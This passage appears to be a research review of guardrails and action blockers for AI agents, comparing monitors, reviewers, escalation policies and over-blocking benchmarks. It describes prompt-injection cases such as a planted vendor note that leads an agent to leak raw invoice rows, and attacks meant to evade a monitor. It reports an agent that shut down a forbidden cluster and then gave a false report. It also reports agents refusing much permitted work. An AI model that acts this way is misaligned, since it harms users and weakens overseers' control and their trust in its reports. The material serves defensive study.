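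Adding a good recovery policy to the stop-only guardrail barely helped. The guardrail's monitor was trained only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often intervened too late to prevent one. A blocker that substitutes actions must therefore detect danger while a safe action is still available.

Two further tests are weaker evidence. In a simulated shop, the guardrail could remove up to five items to bring a cart under $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the small model without the special training succeeded with five. When ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, but the reference controller had supplied the steering direction, so this tested persuasion more than judgement. When the driver followed only advice that seemed urgent, failures fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%.

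### What a substitute requires

ReGuard had to learn from a simulator that reliably reported the outcome of each action, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks have no such simulator. The safety rule also has to stay fixed. According to the appendix of an earlier version, *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), training took 66 hours on one graphics processor for the car and 150 hours for the shop, and the result has no formal guarantee.

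The car's world has two obstacles in fixed places and three steering choices. Sheng and colleagues applied shields to models with millions of states, but nobody can list the states for an agent with shell access. The cancelled job also has no obvious ℓ, because a job either belongs to a colleague or doesn't. An engineer could still write a substitute action by hand, such as suspending the job instead of deleting it. The trade-off between failures and stuck runs probably applies to agents with shell access too, but the percentages from these simulations do not.

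The agent can also find the substitute itself. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a guard model to output "proceed", "refuse" or "update". With "update", the guard returns an explanation of the problem, the agent writes a new plan, and the guard checks it, up to a fixed number of attempts. This needs no simulator of the world, but it relies on the agent to find a safe plan.

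They tested it on tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions in a tool's output. The comparison guard ran in the same loop, but its developers had trained it to rate the safety of tool calls:

| Guard | Qwen3-32B: attacks succeeded | Qwen3-32B: tasks done | GPT-5.1: attacks succeeded | GPT-5.1: tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 1.6% | 27.4% | 70.4% |
| Safety ratings | 4.2% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 52.3% |
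| Feedback for a new plan | 6.1% | 61.6% | 11.4% | 72.8% |

For Qwen3-32B, the feedback guard is better unless a successful attack is more than about 34 times as bad as an unfinished task. For GPT-5.1, which completed most tasks without any guard, that ratio is about 2.6. Above that ratio, the stricter guard is better, even though it loses a fifth of the tasks.

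## Controlled tests of language-model reviewers

Many action blockers are language models that follow written instructions, and the easiest way to make one stricter is to add a sentence saying that failing to block a harmful action is very bad. A good reviewer would then block at a lower level of risk without changing its estimate of the risk. Experimenters can check whether a model does this by changing one part of a prompt or one fact in a scenario and keeping the rest fixed.

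### Telling the reviewer that misses are costly

Kudum and colleagues ran this test on code review. They chose 360 issues from Python projects and took two AI-written patches for each, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Four reviewers (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex) gave 15,792 responses on the 720 patches.

In the main comparison, each reviewer judged 400 patches twice, under two different prompts. The first prompt set a penalty of 1 for either accepting a bad patch or rejecting a good one, and told the reviewer to reject any patch with at least a 50% probability of failure. The second raised the penalty for accepting a bad patch to 10, which lowered the rejection threshold to 9.1%. Both prompts included the same patch, surrounding code and warning or all-clear from a second model, so the reviewer's estimated probability of failure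 should have stayed the same even if its decision changed.

The reported probability moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer. Some of this was noise, because reviewers also gave different answers when given the same prompt twice. In a smaller set of repeated calls, the cost instruction moved answers by 2.0 to 6.8 points more than repetition did, though for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance.

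Learning that bad patches were costly did not make every reviewer more cautious. In a separate controlled set, three of them then rated patches as less likely to fail, by 7 to 10 points on average. Grok's average barely changed because its increases and decreases cancelled out.

The next table gives the average loss per issue under the 10:1 weighting. Each issue has one good patch and one bad one, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have a loss of 1.

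| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decisions | Code applies the threshold to the same probabilities | Code applies the threshold to probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four reviewers did worse than they would have by rejecting every patch. GPT-5.5's loss of 3.74 means it accepted between 27% and 37% of the bad patches, even though the loss weighted each of those mistakes ten times as heavily as rejecting a good patch.

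The reviewers did poorly mainly because their probability estimates got worse when the prompt said that one kind of error was worse than the other. Having ordinary code apply the threshold to those estimates barely helped. The loss fell to about 1 only when the code used the estimates the reviewers had given when both errors were treated as equally bad. Using a more capable reviewer did not prevent the problem. GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate estimates of the four when asked only about risk, but it made the worst decisions under the 10:1 prompt.

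Mistral's answers suggest one way this can happen. After an all-clear, its output matched the threshold printed in the 10:1 prompt exactly in 37 of 80 cases, and never did so in the 80 matching cases where the prompt omitted the threshold. It may have copied the number, or it may have generated a probability to fit a decision to reject. It rejected the patch in all of these cases, so none of these answers led to a bad acceptance. But a team that stored the numbers and reused them later with different error weights would be treating an old threshold as an estimate of risk.

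The cost and the threshold changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them affected the reviewers. The reviewers also had no tools and could not run the code.

Stating penalties in a prompt can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving a model too willing to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer exam questions or abstain, with penalties for a wrong answer of up to 100 times the reward for a right one. As the penalties rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but they kept answering almost every question. Using code to apply the correct threshold to that confidence improved the scores of all ten models listed for the hardest questions, but all ten still scored below a model that never answered.

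A reviewer can also become strict for reasons unrelated to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions, telling them to answer only if their chance of being right was above a stated level. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required chance from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than a percentage point. A developer who adds "deny if unsure" and sees more blocks should therefore vary how harmful a wrong approval is relative to a wrong block before concluding that the reviewer is weighing the two.

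### Estimating the risk first and applying the costs in code

In the alternative described earlier, Kudum and colleagues kept the costs out of the prompt and applied them in code. The code first combines the reviewer's probability of failure, r, with a score, m, from a second model, the monitor:

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁ logit(r) + β₂ logit(m),

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds. The three β values come from patches whose outcome is known, and they correct for a reviewer that is generally too confident or too doubtful.

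At equal costs, this reduced the loss by an average of 0.073 per issue compared with the calibrated reviewer alone. Most of the gain came from the monitor, which was more accurate than three of the four reviewers. Adding those reviewers' scores to the monitor's did not improve its accuracy.

At 10:1 the code rejected every patch, so its loss was exactly 1. That is better than any reviewer's own decisions, but rejecting everything doesn't require a language model. With half the patches bad, accepting one would have required evidence more than ten times as common with good patches as with bad ones. The monitor's evidence was far weaker. When the experimenters reduced its score to a warning or an all-clear, 65% of the good test patches and 45.5% of the bad ones got an all-clear, so an all-clear lowers p only from 50% to 41%.

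The same weak signal would be useful in a project where 10% of patches are bad. An all-clear would lower p to about 7%, so the code would accept the patch. A warning would raise p to about 15%, so the code would reject it. The result at 10:1 therefore depends on this evidence and this balanced test set, and is not an argument against applying costs in code.

Code also used evidence better than the reviewers did. In another test, a warning or all-clear came with a stated reliability of 55%, 80% or 95%. Either the reviewers revised their own estimates in the prompt, or code revised them with Bayes' rule. The code's estimates were more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations of reviewer and reliability. The same warnings moved DeepSeek's and Mistral's estimates in opposite directions.

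A threshold in code still depends on good calibration. Moon calibrated one on a set of trivia questions and applied it to a different set. When the required chance was 75%, the threshold scored worse than adding the "I abstain" line.

### What a record of earlier steps adds

Moving the costs into code does not give the blocker any new evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what a blocker gains from a record of the agent's earlier steps.

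In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so a blocker that sees only this request has no reason to stop it.

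Their monitor, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records every tool call and its effects directly, without relying on the agent's account. When the agent writes a file, the monitor links it to everything the agent read to make it, even if the agent copied very little. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the effect and gives one of three verdicts:

- *unknown*, if the record needed to judge the action is incomplete
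- *violation*, if the record is complete and the effect would break the user's instructions
- *allowed*, in all other cases

The check takes a median of 24 milliseconds and makes no extra calls to a language model. Hossain and colleagues tried it on 120 scripted actions that broke the user's instructions and 120 matching harmless ones:

| Verdict | Violating actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
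| Violation | 107 | 5 |
| Unknown | 6 | 2 |
| Allowed | 7 | 113 |

The monitor detected 89.2% of the violations, counting each "unknown" as a miss. Blocking the unknowns too would lower the miss rate from 10.8% to 5.8% and raise the false-block rate from 4.2% to 5.8%.

They then used the monitor to control two small agents, stopping both violations and unknowns. Each agent had 120 runs with an attack and 120 without, and repeated them with the blocker switched off. Paired runs were identical up to the first critical action:

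| Agent | Blocker | Attacked runs with an unsafe effect | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 5.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 48.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 5.8% | 88.3% |

With Llama, the blocker prevented 46 unsafe runs and lost four harmless tasks. This ratio looks favorable partly because half the runs contained an attack. If only one run in 100 did, the blocker would lose about nine harmless tasks for every unsafe run it prevented.

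Incomplete records mostly harmed legitimate work, because the blocker stopped every unknown case. When the monitor received only part of the record, Llama completed 76.7% of the harmless tasks, and the blocker lost 12 tasks instead of four. If one run in 100 were attacked, about 27 tasks would be lost for each unsafe run prevented. Unsafe effects rose only from 5.0% to 6.7% of attacked runs, even though the monitor detected 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69.

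Hossain and colleagues also removed parts of the monitor one at a time. It detected 48 of those 80 violations without the links between files, 16 without any memory of earlier steps, and 30 without the user's instructions. Removing the instructions also raised false alerts from 5 to 15 in 120. A blocker therefore needs to know what the user allowed, not only what the agent did.

A fixed set of attacks designed to get around the monitor lowered its detection to 60 of 80 and raised the number of unsafe runs from six to twelve. All the attacks were scripted variations on 24 templates, and the test assumed that nobody could tamper with the record. An attacker who could cause gaps in the record could at least stop legitimate work.

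A reviewer with too little evidence can also leave most wrongful blocks in place. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a language model that reviews calls a stricter system has flagged, without seeing what the agent's tools returned. It released only one of 238 malicious calls, but also only 23 of 73 legitimate ones. It tended to keep the flag because it could not check where a call's arguments had come from.

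### Showing the record to a person

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether the record helps people. They assigned 80 volunteers to four approval screens, 20 to each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, and half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
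| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and a log in time order added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen quotes the user's original instruction and describes what the action would do given the earlier steps. For the invoices, it shows that the attachment was built from raw rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The screen links to the supporting records, and the reviewer makes the judgement.

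From the first screen to the last, unsafe approvals fell by 31 percentage points and legitimate approvals by 6. The volunteers became better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and somewhat stricter. Most of the improvement came from seeing more facts, and the benefit of organizing them is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the last screen than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 lower to 3.8 higher. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several linked steps, whether they saw the log or the last screen.

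Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the requests they should have refused, which matters for any blocker that relies on escalation. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, and people who rarely see an unsafe request may do worse.

### Reading the agent's internal state

The ledger shows what an agent did, but not whether it believed it was allowed to. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, looked for that belief in the agent's *activations*, the numbers a language model computes at each layer as it processes text. Their *readout* is a weighted sum of these numbers, trained to be high when the agent is about to take an unauthorized action. Computing it requires access to the model's activations, so they used four open-weight agents.

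They built 24 kinds of task, each in two versions that differ in a single fact. In one task, which closely resembles the cancelled job, an agent has to reduce a cloud bill and finds a computing cluster that it could shut down. In the forbidden version, a note says that another team has reserved the cluster and that nobody may stop it. In one run, an agent stopped the cluster anyway and then asked for permission as if the cluster were still running. When the owner refused, the agent reported that it could not meet the target.

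Late requests like this were a strong sign of a false report. Among 1,081 violations by agents that had seen the deciding fact, 70% of reports after a late request were false, compared with 8% of other reports. A blocker avoids this problem if it sends the request itself before the action runs.

Fayyazi and colleagues trained the readout on violations, on the same critical actions when they were authorized, and on harmless actions, so it could not succeed just by recognizing dangerous commands. On new scenarios, it flagged 84% to 98% of violations and 7% to 14% of authorized critical actions, depending on the agent.

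They compared it with a simple classifier trained on the text of the run and with a language model that read the run, including the agent's reasoning. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable action, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| What the monitor had to distinguish | Internal readout | Text classifier | Language-model monitor |
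|---|---|---|---|
| Future violations, just after the agent read the deciding fact | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Violations from other actions, just before the tool call | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Violations from the same action when authorized | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The last row is the most relevant to hidden state, and the outside monitors did slightly better there. The permission was written in the text, where they could read it. Many deployed blockers see less of the run than these monitors did. The readout might be more useful to them, but the study did not test that.

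The readout's clear advantage over the language-model monitor is speed. A call to the monitor took 33 seconds when run on its own, longer than a turn took for any of the three agents with reported times. Scoring an action with the readout took 32 to 97 milliseconds, including an extra pass through the agent's model. The monitor reasoned at length before answering, so a briefer one would narrow the gap. When Fayyazi and colleagues used each method to block a single turn at matched false-alarm settings, they found no significant difference in how many violations the two methods prevented.

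When an agent was under pressure to keep permissions out of its written reasoning, a readout of the agent's internals predicted false reports after a violation better than a language-model monitor did, with an AUROC of 0.81 versus 0.65. The monitor was more useful for blocking the violation itself. Under the same pressure, it flagged 96% of violating turns, while the readout flagged 85%.

### From an accurate score to a working blocker

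*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could make agents less successful when its warnings triggered interventions. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore followed each run for several turns after an intervention.

When the readout flagged an action, the software adjusted the agent's activations to steer it away from the violation and had it write the turn again. Intervening only once often didn't help. With Gemma-4 as the agent, 70% of the violations it stopped happened later in the run. Checking every action worked much better, but repeated false alarms reduced the authorized work done by two agents by about 5 or 6 percentage points.

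The best version steered the agent at the first flag and sent every later flag to an approver:

| Agent | Violations without blocker | Violations with blocker | Authorized work completed without blocker | Authorized work completed with blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 70% | 9% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% | 7% | 95.5% | 95% |
| Muse | 35% | 20% | 100% | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 78% | 60% | 93% | 93.5% |

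The starting rates are high because each test began just before a point where the agent had previously broken a rule. In ordinary runs of these scenarios, agents broke the rules 2% to 13% of the time after reading the deciding fact. The blocker preserved almost all the authorized work, but gpt-oss still committed most of its violations.

The readout also detects only what the agent believes. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in tool outputs, the readout initially flagged 7% to 9% of the injected actions because the agents mistook the planted text for the user's request. After Fayyazi and colleagues retrained the readout on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it flagged 88% to 89%. On new tasks, the blocker cut the attack success rate from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss, with little or no loss of ordinary work.

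Honest mistakes are harder to catch. In a customer-service test, most of the rules gpt-oss broke were ones it had not checked, and violations occurred in about 14% of episodes without the blocker and 15% with it. If an agent wrongly believes that a job belongs to the user, its activations may contain nothing for the readout to find, so the blocker would do better to look up the job's owner.

### Denying unclear cases or escalating them

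The approver in those results was a simulated person who always applied each scenario's permission rule correctly. Fayyazi and colleagues then tried a language model in that role. It read the instructions, tool calls and results, but not the agent's reasoning, and was told to deny a request when authorization was unclear.

The model agreed with the simulated person on 61% of 521 requests. It approved 65 requests that the person had denied, but these were harmless actions such as reading files and sending messages. It also denied 139 that the person had approved. In the worst case, these denials would have reduced completed work from 100% to 94.5% for Gemma-4 and from 99.5% to 85% for Muse.

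They then let the same model answer "escalate" as well as "approve" or "deny", and passed the escalated requests to the simulated person. Worst-case completion rose to 100% for Gemma-4 and 96% for Muse. The violation rate stayed within one percentage point of its level when the simulated person reviewed requests alone. The model escalated 25% of requests, so the person answered a quarter as many questions as before.

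The model could apparently recognize most of the cases it could not judge, and work was lost because it had been told to deny requests when uncertain. However, Fayyazi and colleagues calculated these figures from logged requests rather than running new episodes in which an escalation could change what the agent did next. The simulated person also never made a mistake.

### When "unknown" should be a separate answer

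A blocker will still meet cases it cannot decide, even if it keeps costs out of the model's prompt and takes its evidence from a record the agent cannot edit. In *FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking the work of financial agents, the blocker rejects a claim only when an authoritative check proves a violation. It abstains if a required check cannot finish or if only a learned model objects. Separating rejection from abstention is useful because a proven violation and a missing record may call for different responses.

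Which response is best depends on what escalation costs. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) works through an example in which a test has failed and a recent change may be to blame. Ignoring a real fault costs two hours of work, undoing a harmless change costs one hour, and asking a person costs a quarter of an hour. Asking is cheapest when the probability of a real fault is between 12.5% and 75%. In terms of an action blocker, if escalation costs C_E and the person is always right, the blocker should escalate when

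C_E / C_M < p < 1 − C_E / C_B.

An estimate of p matters only near these two limits. In the example, it makes no difference whether p is 30% or 50%.

The ledger results give a rough idea of how much real reviewers' mistakes matter. The table combines the ledger's verdict counts with invented figures: 2% of actions are harmful, and the penalty is 10 for a missed harm, 1 for a false block and 0.25 for an escalation. The last column assumes that the person approves 24.2% of unsafe requests and refuses 14.2% of legitimate ones, as the volunteers did with the best screen.

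| Ledger's verdict | p | Allow | Block | Escalate, perfect person | Escalate, person with the volunteers' error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 30% | 3.04 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| Unknown | 6% | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Allowed | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

If the person reviewing escalated actions made no errors, the blocker should escalate both violations and unknowns. At the volunteers' error rates, it should block violations, escalate unknowns and allow the rest. A blocker that merged violations and unknowns into one verdict could not treat them differently.

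Escalating unknowns has a small advantage here, based on only eight unknown verdicts. With the other figures unchanged, escalating is best when a missed harm is about 9 to 40 times as bad as a false block. At lower ratios the blocker should allow the action, and at higher ratios it should block the action itself, because the person reviewing escalated actions would approve too many harmful ones.

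Adding escalation as a third answer doesn't make up for weak evidence either. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a language-model guard scored 125 deliberately difficult actions, with a larger penalty for a missed danger than for a false alarm. The policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything, because the guard could avoid missing dangerous actions only by flagging nearly all the safe ones. This matches the code reviewers' result at 10:1, except that a person has to handle all the escalated cases.

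## Benchmark evidence on legitimate work lost to guardrails

The expected-cost rule requires a value for C_B, the cost of a false block, which depends on whether the agent recovers. Benchmarks measure over-blocking by counting refusals of harmless prompts, blocks of legitimate tool calls, or tasks that agents no longer complete. These measures can give very different results for the same blocker.

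### From refused prompts to lost tasks

The oldest of these benchmarks test chatbots. XSTest (2024) collects safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench (2025) does the same with a larger, harder set. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTBOUNDARY* that both benchmarks score only text replies, so they cannot show whether an agent would have used a tool properly. The two benchmarks did establish that alarming words are poor evidence of harmful intent, which applies equally to a blocker reading a deletion command.

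Experimenters measure the false-block rate by sending legitimate tool calls to the blocker and counting how many it stops. This test is easy to run because it needs no agent, but that also means it cannot show what an agent would do after a block. The task completion rate reflects whether agents recover from blocks, but it is much noisier because agents take a different path on every run and fail many tasks for unrelated reasons.

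Let q be the probability that a false block loses the task, V the value of the task, and d the cost of the delay. Then

C_B = d + qV.

Suppose the delay is negligible and a missed harm is as bad as 50 lost tasks. If every false block loses a task, the blocking threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If only one in eight false blocks loses a task, the threshold falls to about 0.25%. A developer whose agents recover well can therefore justify a stricter blocker.

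### Many false blocks, little lost work

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of q by comparing results at different blocking thresholds. GPT-5.4 agents worked on 50 sets of software issues, once normally and once with a compromised agent among them. A much smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, gave each action a suspicion score from 0 to 1 without seeing the earlier actions, and the experiment's software blocked actions whose scores reached the threshold.

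| Threshold | Attacks succeeded | Ordinary work completed | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocker | 72% | 55.5% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 59.5% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 58.0% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 52.0% | 27 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the blocker wrongly stopped at least one action in 14 of the 50 ordinary tasks (28%). Agents usually tried something else, so the completion rate was only 3.5 percentage points lower than without a blocker (95% interval from 9.0 points lower to 2.0 points higher). If the false blocks caused the whole drop, they made about one in eight of the affected tasks fail, though the interval is consistent with anything from none to about one in three.

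The 0.9 threshold produces one-ninth as many false blocks as 0.5. Its task completion rate is 7.5 points higher, but neither setting differs clearly from having no blocker on that measure. The choice between them depends on whether the 7.5-point gap is real, and fifty tasks are too few to tell. If one task in 100 had a compromised agent, the stricter 0.5 threshold would prevent about 0.18 attacks per 100 tasks and might lose seven ordinary tasks or none.

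### What an agent learns from a denial

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording of a block matters. Its blocker checks each call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It gets facts, such as whether the customer owns an order and has confirmed an exchange, from the service's own database and a record of earlier steps. If a required fact is missing, it blocks the call.

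Five Qwen models handled 278 simulated customer-service tasks each, in retail, airlines and telecoms. In one condition a denial said only that the call had not run. In another it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Model | No blocker | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
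| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8 | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7 | 75.9 | 71.2 |
| All | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

The 3.8-point drop with bare denials is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The 1.8-point drop with feedback (p = 0.21) and the two-point advantage of feedback over bare denials (p = 0.13) could both be due to chance. That advantage is more believable because feedback also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%.

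The largest model is an apparent exception, since it did worst with feedback. Of the 43 tasks it solved with bare denials but failed with feedback, 35 involved no denials in the feedback run, so feedback cannot explain those 35 failures. Each task ran only once per condition, so the 2-billion-parameter model's 4.4-point gain over having no blocker may also be due to chance.

Most of these stops were correct under the written rules, unlike the false blocks in ORBIT. A correct stop can still prevent a legitimate task from being completed if the agent never finds the permitted way to do it. Some of the 1,702 stops were more doubtful, because 164 came only from two rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy and 72 came from faults in the software that gathers the facts.

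Without the blocker, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The blocker prevented all such calls. Taken at face value, the measured differences amount to about 53 lost tasks with bare denials and 25 with feedback. That is roughly two lost tasks for each bad run prevented with bare denials, and one with feedback. This tradeoff seems reasonable if the forbidden call would have sent someone's refund to the wrong account.

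Software can also correct a denied call. Sankar and colleagues searched recorded denials for a small edit that the rules would permit, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. They found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, usually within a few milliseconds. In 22 of those 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction on its own, and 16 of those 22 tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. Supplying the correction might rescue some of those 66 tasks, but no agent in the experiment received one, and agents that spot a fix may be doing better overall.

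In a second benchmark from the same paper, agents could read customers' records and public data, but the blocker had no record of permission to change anything because nobody had granted it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4% while task completion stayed at about 75%. The blocker was equally strict in both cases, so most of the lost task completion came from missing permissions that an operator could have granted.

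The most capable agent lost the most legitimate work to guardrails. Task completion fell from 74.9% to 18.1% for the largest model and from 20.2% to 10.3% for the smallest. A blocker cannot cause the failure of a task that the agent would have failed anyway, so tests with weak agents understate over-blocking.

### The price of catching the last few attacks

In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) sent 280 harmful and 50 legitimate actions straight to a blocker, with no agent involved, and measured how many it blocked. The blocker combines fixed rules, a classifier trained on prompt-injection text, and a language model that sees the proposed action but none of the conversation. By default, seven kinds of action, including writing files and sending email, skip the classifier and go to the language model. At maximum security, the classifier checks every action.

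| Setting | Harmful actions allowed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 3 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 0 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false blocks. It labelled ordinary file contents and email bodies as attacks with a confidence of 1.00, so raising its threshold would not have helped. The language model caused the other four, on commands it could not classify without context about what the agent was doing. Fokou deliberately withheld that context so that an attacker could not use it to influence the verdict.

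Those four blocks also cast doubt on the zero in the default row. The commands follow the same path in both settings, and Fokou attributes the difference to the language model's varying answers, so another default run might have blocked some of them. Even without that variation, zero false blocks in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. A test would need roughly 7,000 legitimate actions with no false blocks to confirm a rate of 1 in 1,900, which is low enough for most long sessions to run uninterrupted.

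Fokou also added rules after early tests exposed gaps, then reported results for the refined version. This is a normal way to develop a security policy, but it makes the final figures optimistic for untested actions.

In the test, maximum security stops three more attacks and blocks 18 more legitimate actions, so it looks worthwhile if a missed harm is more than six times as bad as a false block. But most of the actions in the test were harmful. If 2% were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 1,600 extra false blocks for every extra harm prevented. A developer who relied on the test counts would therefore choose a setting that is far too strict.

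### Stacking safeguards

Developers often add a second or third blocker in case the first misses something. If any of them can stop an action, their false blocks can add up. Provided that none of them changes the others' inputs, three blockers that each stop 5% of legitimate actions will together stop between 5% and 15%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

That condition failed in the tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and fairly permissive chat model. Some filtered the prompt or read the model's activations. Others changed how the model answered, one by adding a cautious system prompt and another by taking a vote over slightly altered copies of the request. They counted a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt got no answer:

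| Set-up | 100 harmless prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model only | 26% | 35% |
| Refused with at least one safeguard tested separately | 60% | 90% |
| All seven running together | 83% | 99.5% |

With all the safeguards combined, the system refused 23 of the 100 prompts that the model had answered with each safeguard alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these refusals to interactions between safeguards, because the cautious prompt and the voting change the answer and some other safeguards then examine the changed version. Adding up the false-refusal rates measured for each safeguard would have missed these refusals.

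The extra safeguards added little protection. Under the main attack, harmful requests succeeded 3% of the time with the guard model alone and 2.3% with all seven safeguards, a difference well within chance. The guard model was weaker against another kind of attack, so a second layer could still be useful, but the seven safeguards together refused nearly every OR-Bench prompt.

These are chat prompts, and an action blocker that only vetoes tool calls would avoid some of the interactions. The calibration problem is more likely to carry over to action blockers. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of the activation-reading safeguards to block 1% of ordinary instructions. Adding it raised refusals from 8% to 26% on the 100 harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones. A false-block rate measured on ordinary work can greatly understate the rate on work that looks risky.

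### The same workflow, permitted and forbidden

Yang and colleagues built 1,000 families of four tasks to test cases where legitimate work looks risky. The tasks in a family share the same tools and general workflow but differ in whether the action is permitted and whether it looks dangerous. Permission can depend on a single fact, such as whether a file is going to an internal folder or to the public.

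The main comparison is between permitted tasks with alarming wording and forbidden tasks with routine wording. Because both the permission and the wording differ, it does not isolate the effect of the fact that determines whether a task is permitted. It can still help show whether a model reacts only to wording, since such a model would refuse the permitted tasks and carry out the forbidden ones. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the permitted ones, which looks more like general caution than a reaction to wording. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9% and 40.4% on the same measures.

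Lack of skill does not explain most of the lost work. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the permitted tasks, and an "uncensored" version of the same model completed 90.2%. The uncensored version was also much less safe, avoiding unsafe actions in 66.4% of the forbidden tasks, compared with 97.4% for the original.

All of these figures come from the agents' own restraint. Yang and colleagues also added an outside blocker, GuardAgent, which writes a small program from safety rules and uses it to check tool calls:

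| Agent | Permitted tasks completed: alone | With blocker | Forbidden tasks handled safely: alone | With blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 18.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% | 36.4% | 91.2% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% | 26.0% | 87.2% | 94.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5% | 26.8% | 83.5% | 91.9% |

The blocker improved Gemini's safety by 7.7 points with almost no loss of completed work. With GPT-5.5, it had hardly any unsafe behaviour to prevent, and it stopped more than a third of the permitted tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. A developer therefore has to test a blocker together with the agent it will supervise.

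Yang and colleagues had more success with a model that rewrites the agent's reasoning just before the agent acts. With this method, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the permitted tasks and its safety on the forbidden ones did not change, but its safety score across all four kinds of task fell by 3.9 points. Because the method does not judge the agent's actions from outside, it offers no protection against an agent that ignores the correction.

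### How far to trust the benchmarks

The sets of legitimate work are often very small. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) collected 126 legitimate runs and 544 successful attacks from two existing benchmarks. One of the seven agents had only 11 legitimate runs, so a single false block would change its false-block rate by nine percentage points.

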